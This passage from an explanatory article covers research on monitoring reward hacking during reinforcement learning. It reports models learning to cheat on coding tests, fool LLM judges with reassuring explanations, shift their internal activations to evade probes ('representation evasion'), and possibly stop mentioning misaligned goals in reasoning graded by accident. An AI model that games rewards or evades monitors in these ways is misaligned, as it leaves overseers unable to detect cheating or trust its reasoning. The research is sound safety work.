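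One monitor was a *probe*, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations. The researchers trained it on data from other settings; for the coding environment, for instance, they used examples of deception. The other monitor was an LLM judge, Qwen3 235B, which rated each response for signs of reward hacking.

Both monitors return a score, so the researchers had to choose the score at which they raise an alarm. As a standard setting, they aimed for a false-positive rate of 5%, meaning that the monitor flags one in twenty innocent responses in a validation set. The judge gives only whole numbers, so its actual rate was 3.5%. For the coding probe, the researchers set the threshold on the deception data, and the rate didn't carry over to code:

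| Intended false-positive rate | Innocent coding responses flagged | Cheating responses flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8% | 13% |
| 5% | 9.6% | 51% |
| 10% | 39.7% | 88% |

At the standard setting, the probe missed about half of the cheating before training had put any pressure on it.

#### Why the plain penalties failed

Most coding runs still ended in cheating when every flagged response received a fixed penalty. The resulting models solved only slightly more problems than the untrained model when the judge was the monitor, and slightly fewer when the judge was the probe.

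Part of the reason is that the monitors' mistakes followed a pattern. Wong and colleagues built artificial monitors by taking the correct labels and flipping some at random, so there was no pattern to exploit. Artificial monitors with 70% and 90% accuracy did at least as well as real monitors that were equally or more accurate before training. The rewards help explain this. With a penalty of 3 points and a 90% accurate artificial monitor, cheating earns on average

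$$3.5 - 0.9 \times 3 = 0.8$$

An honest attempt that succeeds 35% of the time, about the rate when cheating emerges, earns

$$0.5 + 0.35 \times 3 - 0.1 \times 3 = 1.25$$

so honest work pays better. With a real monitor, the 0.9 isn't fixed. Once the policy finds a form of cheating that the monitor misses, the reward for cheating rises towards 3.5.

This happened in two stages against the probe. The policy first moved towards cheating that the probe had misjudged from the start. Later, when cheating was already common, the model's internal activity also changed so that the probe gave the same text a lower score. The researchers measured this by running the responses through the trained and untrained models and comparing the probe's scores. They call this second change *representation evasion*, and an ordinary penalty in the reward was enough to cause it. They consider it the more worrying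 of the two because it leaves no visible sign in the text and could also mislead other tools that read a model's internals.

Cheating responses that fooled the LLM judge were more likely to include explanations or reassuring test output. The share of cheating responses with an explanation after the code rose from 5% in unmonitored runs to 29% in runs with the judge. But the correlation between these explanations and the judge's accuracy was only −0.03, so they can explain very little of the judge's failure by themselves.

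The policy's new habits also lowered the accuracy of judges that had no part in training. In three runs, accuracy fell by 43% for the judge used in the reward and by 30% to 34% for three other judges. A developer who used one of those three as an outside check would have found some of the cheating but missed much of it.

#### What helped

*A stronger signal.* Small penalties and monitors that rarely raised an alarm didn't stop the cheating, and the policy had no need to evade them. Wong and colleagues measured how much of the reward came from the monitor during the first 20 steps:

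$$\text{average of } \frac{|r_{\text{monitor}}|}{|r_{\text{format}}| + |r_{\text{correct}}|}$$

Here $r_{\text{monitor}}$ is the penalty, and the other two terms are the rewards for valid and for correct code. As this ratio rose, fewer runs ended in cheating (correlation −0.65), but the probe runs showed more representation evasion. At the extreme, with a double-weight penalty that grew with the monitor's score, 40% of runs ended with a model that gave only wrong answers, because lowering the monitor's score earned more reward than solving problems.

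The researchers also tried screening, which drops flagged responses from training instead of penalising them. Screening with the probe prevented representation evasion entirely, though the policy could still cheat in ways the probe had never detected. Screening with the LLM judge had no benefit.

Four judges did about equally well on a fixed test before training, but the more capable ones worked better during training. The trained model solved 19.4% of test problems with GLM 5.1 as the judge and 12.7% with Qwen3 235B. Letting the judge reason before scoring improved Qwen3 235B but made GLM 5.1 worse.

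All ten unmonitored runs cheated on the standard problems, where the model started with a success rate of 20%, but only six cheated on an easier set, where it started at 49%. The formula for honest attempts suggests why. Under the 90% accurate monitor, honest work would earn 0.8 at a 20% success rate, which is no more than cheating would earn, and 1.67 at 49%.

The researchers trained a new probe on examples of cheating from three unmonitored runs in the same environment. When they repeated those runs with the same random seeds and the new probe, the model neither cheated nor showed representation evasion. In seven runs with new seeds, the probe still suppressed the cheating, but the model's internal activity shifted about as much as with the original probe. Such a probe seems to resist evasion only in a near-repeat of the run that produced its training data, and few developers can afford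 to run their training twice.

#### The two other environments

Wong and colleagues then applied these lessons to the medical and biography environments. They lowered the alarm threshold and replaced hard tasks with easier ones. They also used a more capable model for the judge and screening for the probe.

| Environment | Monitor | Effect of the plain version on cheating | Effect of the improved version |
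|---|---|---|---|
| Medical chat | Probe | None | Down 22.4 points |
| Medical chat | LLM judge | Some reduction | Down 23.2 points |
| Biographies | Probe | None | Down 9 points |
| Biographies | LLM judge | None | Down 86.2 points |

In the medical chat, both improved versions reduced cheating to the level of a model trained without the loophole. Performance fell by 1.2 points with the probe and did not fall with the judge. But with its lower threshold, the improved probe flagged 48% of the innocent answers in held-out medical responses, along with 75% of the cheating. That is far above the 5% setting the study started with, and screening with this probe would discard many good answers.

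The biography judge stopped the cheating, but the model still didn't learn everything it should have. The text supported 32% of the model's claims, compared with 49% after training without the loophole. The biography probe flagged only about 30% of the cheating biographies that appeared during training, and the easier tasks and the screening made its results slightly worse.

These results are encouraging for output monitors, especially capable ones with a low threshold. But they come from one small model and from loopholes the researchers already understood and could label. A developer facing an unknown form of cheating couldn't check whether fewer alarms meant less cheating. Wong and colleagues say monitoring is no substitute for careful environment design.

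### Reasoning exposed to graders by accident

OpenAI's advice to leave the chain of thought out of the reward has been hard to follow. The error mentioned earlier, which exposed Claude Mythos Preview's reasoning in about 8% of training episodes, also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A smaller error had already affected Opus 4.6, mostly near the end of its training, so Redwood Research counts at least two independent technical errors at Anthropic. Opus 4's reasoning had also been exposed, apparently because Anthropic hadn't decided whether to avoid this.

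Redwood's criticism is mainly about process. Many groups probably build environments in parallel, and Redwood speculates that nobody was responsible for checking them all for this mistake. Redwood adds that Anthropic's safety case for these models relied little on readable reasoning, so the incidents may not represent how carefully the company handles measures it does rely on.

It is uncertain how much these errors changed the models. Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt guesses that Anthropic's models put less of their reasoning into words than OpenAI's do. He also guesses that training is largely responsible, but that the accidental exposures aren't the main cause. He suspects that the models don't sharply separate their private reasoning from their answers, so training on the answers also affects the reasoning.

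In the same review, Redwood praised OpenAI for seemingly keeping its models' reasoning out of the reward. OpenAI later built a system to check this, ran it on past training, and found that some LLM graders had seen the reasoning of the models they scored. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of trajectories. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examines OpenAI's account, which the company had shared in draft.

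#### The evidence that little harm was done

According to Redwood, OpenAI first checked whether giving graders the reasoning had changed their scores. Graders with the reasoning agreed with graders without it about as often as two graders without it agreed with each other when their prompts differed slightly.

OpenAI then looked at a *monitorability score*, which measures how well a monitor can detect properties of a model's behaviour from its reasoning and actions. The score comes from the paper *Monitoring monitorability*, and Redwood found no major problem with the method. The score stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training. OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant, another affected model, and found no effect on its score, but it didn't repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

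OpenAI also ran experiments that deliberately rewarded certain properties of the reasoning, such as sounding more confident. The training tested wasn't enough to change those properties, even though all but one of the experiments used more affected samples than any released model had.

Redwood considers this moderately strong evidence. It rules out a large, easily measured effect, and Redwood says it removes about 80% of the extra concern the news would otherwise have raised about deploying these models.

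#### Why rare effects remain possible

The comparison between graders can't detect a small influence. If two graders that never see the reasoning disagree 3% of the time because of their prompts, a further 1% of disagreement from seeing the reasoning could go unnoticed. Frontier training is so large that a small influence might still matter. Redwood supposes, for illustration, a run of ten trillion tokens. If the reasoning changed the score in 1% of the affected 1.5%, that would be

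$$0.01 \times 0.015 \times 10^{13} = 1.5 \times 10^9$$

or 1.5 billion tokens. Redwood thinks this could exceed the training in almost all published research on how quickly such pressure makes reasoning less informative. The real size of OpenAI's runs is a trade secret.

Redwood also describes a case that the monitorability score might miss. Suppose a model mentions a misaligned goal, such as a desire for power, in 0.1% of the affected trajectories, and the grader penalises the model only in those. They make up 15 in every million trajectories overall (the review gives a figure ten times as high, apparently by mistake). The model could learn to stop mentioning the goal while the rest of its reasoning stayed the same. OpenAI's experiments don't show whether this would happen, because a rarely mentioned goal may respond to training at a different rate from a confident tone.

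OpenAI staff told Redwood that they considered this case unlikely but couldn't share their reasons. Redwood estimates a perhaps 3% chance that the exposure led these models to suppress mentions of power-seeking or other concerning matters. Even then, it expects the reasoning would usually still reveal an attempt to do something harmful. The main harm would be losing early evidence that a model had bad aims. Later models trained on its outputs could also inherit the problem.

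This is reassuring only to the extent that one trusts OpenAI. Redwood says the published evidence would not convince a reader who assumed the company had reported selectively.

### Should graders see the reasoning?

In guidelines for reinforcement learning published on 29 September 2026, OpenAI said that automated graders should not be able to see a model's step-by-step reasoning (The Indian Express, *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*). It also recommended tuning graders to penalise models that try to exploit their environments. OpenAI therefore wants graders to base penalties for cheating on what the model does.

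A grader that cannot read the reasoning would reward any misbehaviour it missed. In the 2025 work, the monitor without access to the reasoning missed 40% of the instances of two simple tricks. A developer can partly make up for this by having a separate monitor read the reasoning and using its alarms to find environments that need repair, though this introduces the slight selection effect that Baker and colleagues describe.

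Hiding the reasoning from graders also doesn't stop training from changing it. The same weights produce the reasoning and the answer, and an algorithm that gives one advantage to the whole attempt reinforces both. Wong and colleagues cite a 2026 finding by Drori and colleagues that supervising only the outputs can still make the chain of thought less revealing. Redwood thinks it very plausible that this spillover, or training on the outputs of earlier models, matters more than OpenAI's small amount of accidental grading. It warns activists and companies against focusing too much on keeping graders away from the reasoning, since that may not be enough.

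Other parts of the training algorithm may also matter. Golechha, Black and Bloom compared two runs in which a model learned to cheat on coding tasks. The model's reasoning stopped matching its actions in the run with a KL penalty, which keeps the policy close to its starting model, but not in the run without one. The penalty may favour reasoning that looks like the starting model's, which would seldom have contained plans to cheat. Two runs are too few to establish this, and the researchers call the work preliminary.

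No rule about graders covers all these routes, so developers also have to measure whether the reasoning remains informative. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it evaluates monitorability during training and again before deployment. Such measurements can catch a broad decline in time to change the training, but a model that stopped mentioning one rare goal could still score the same as before.
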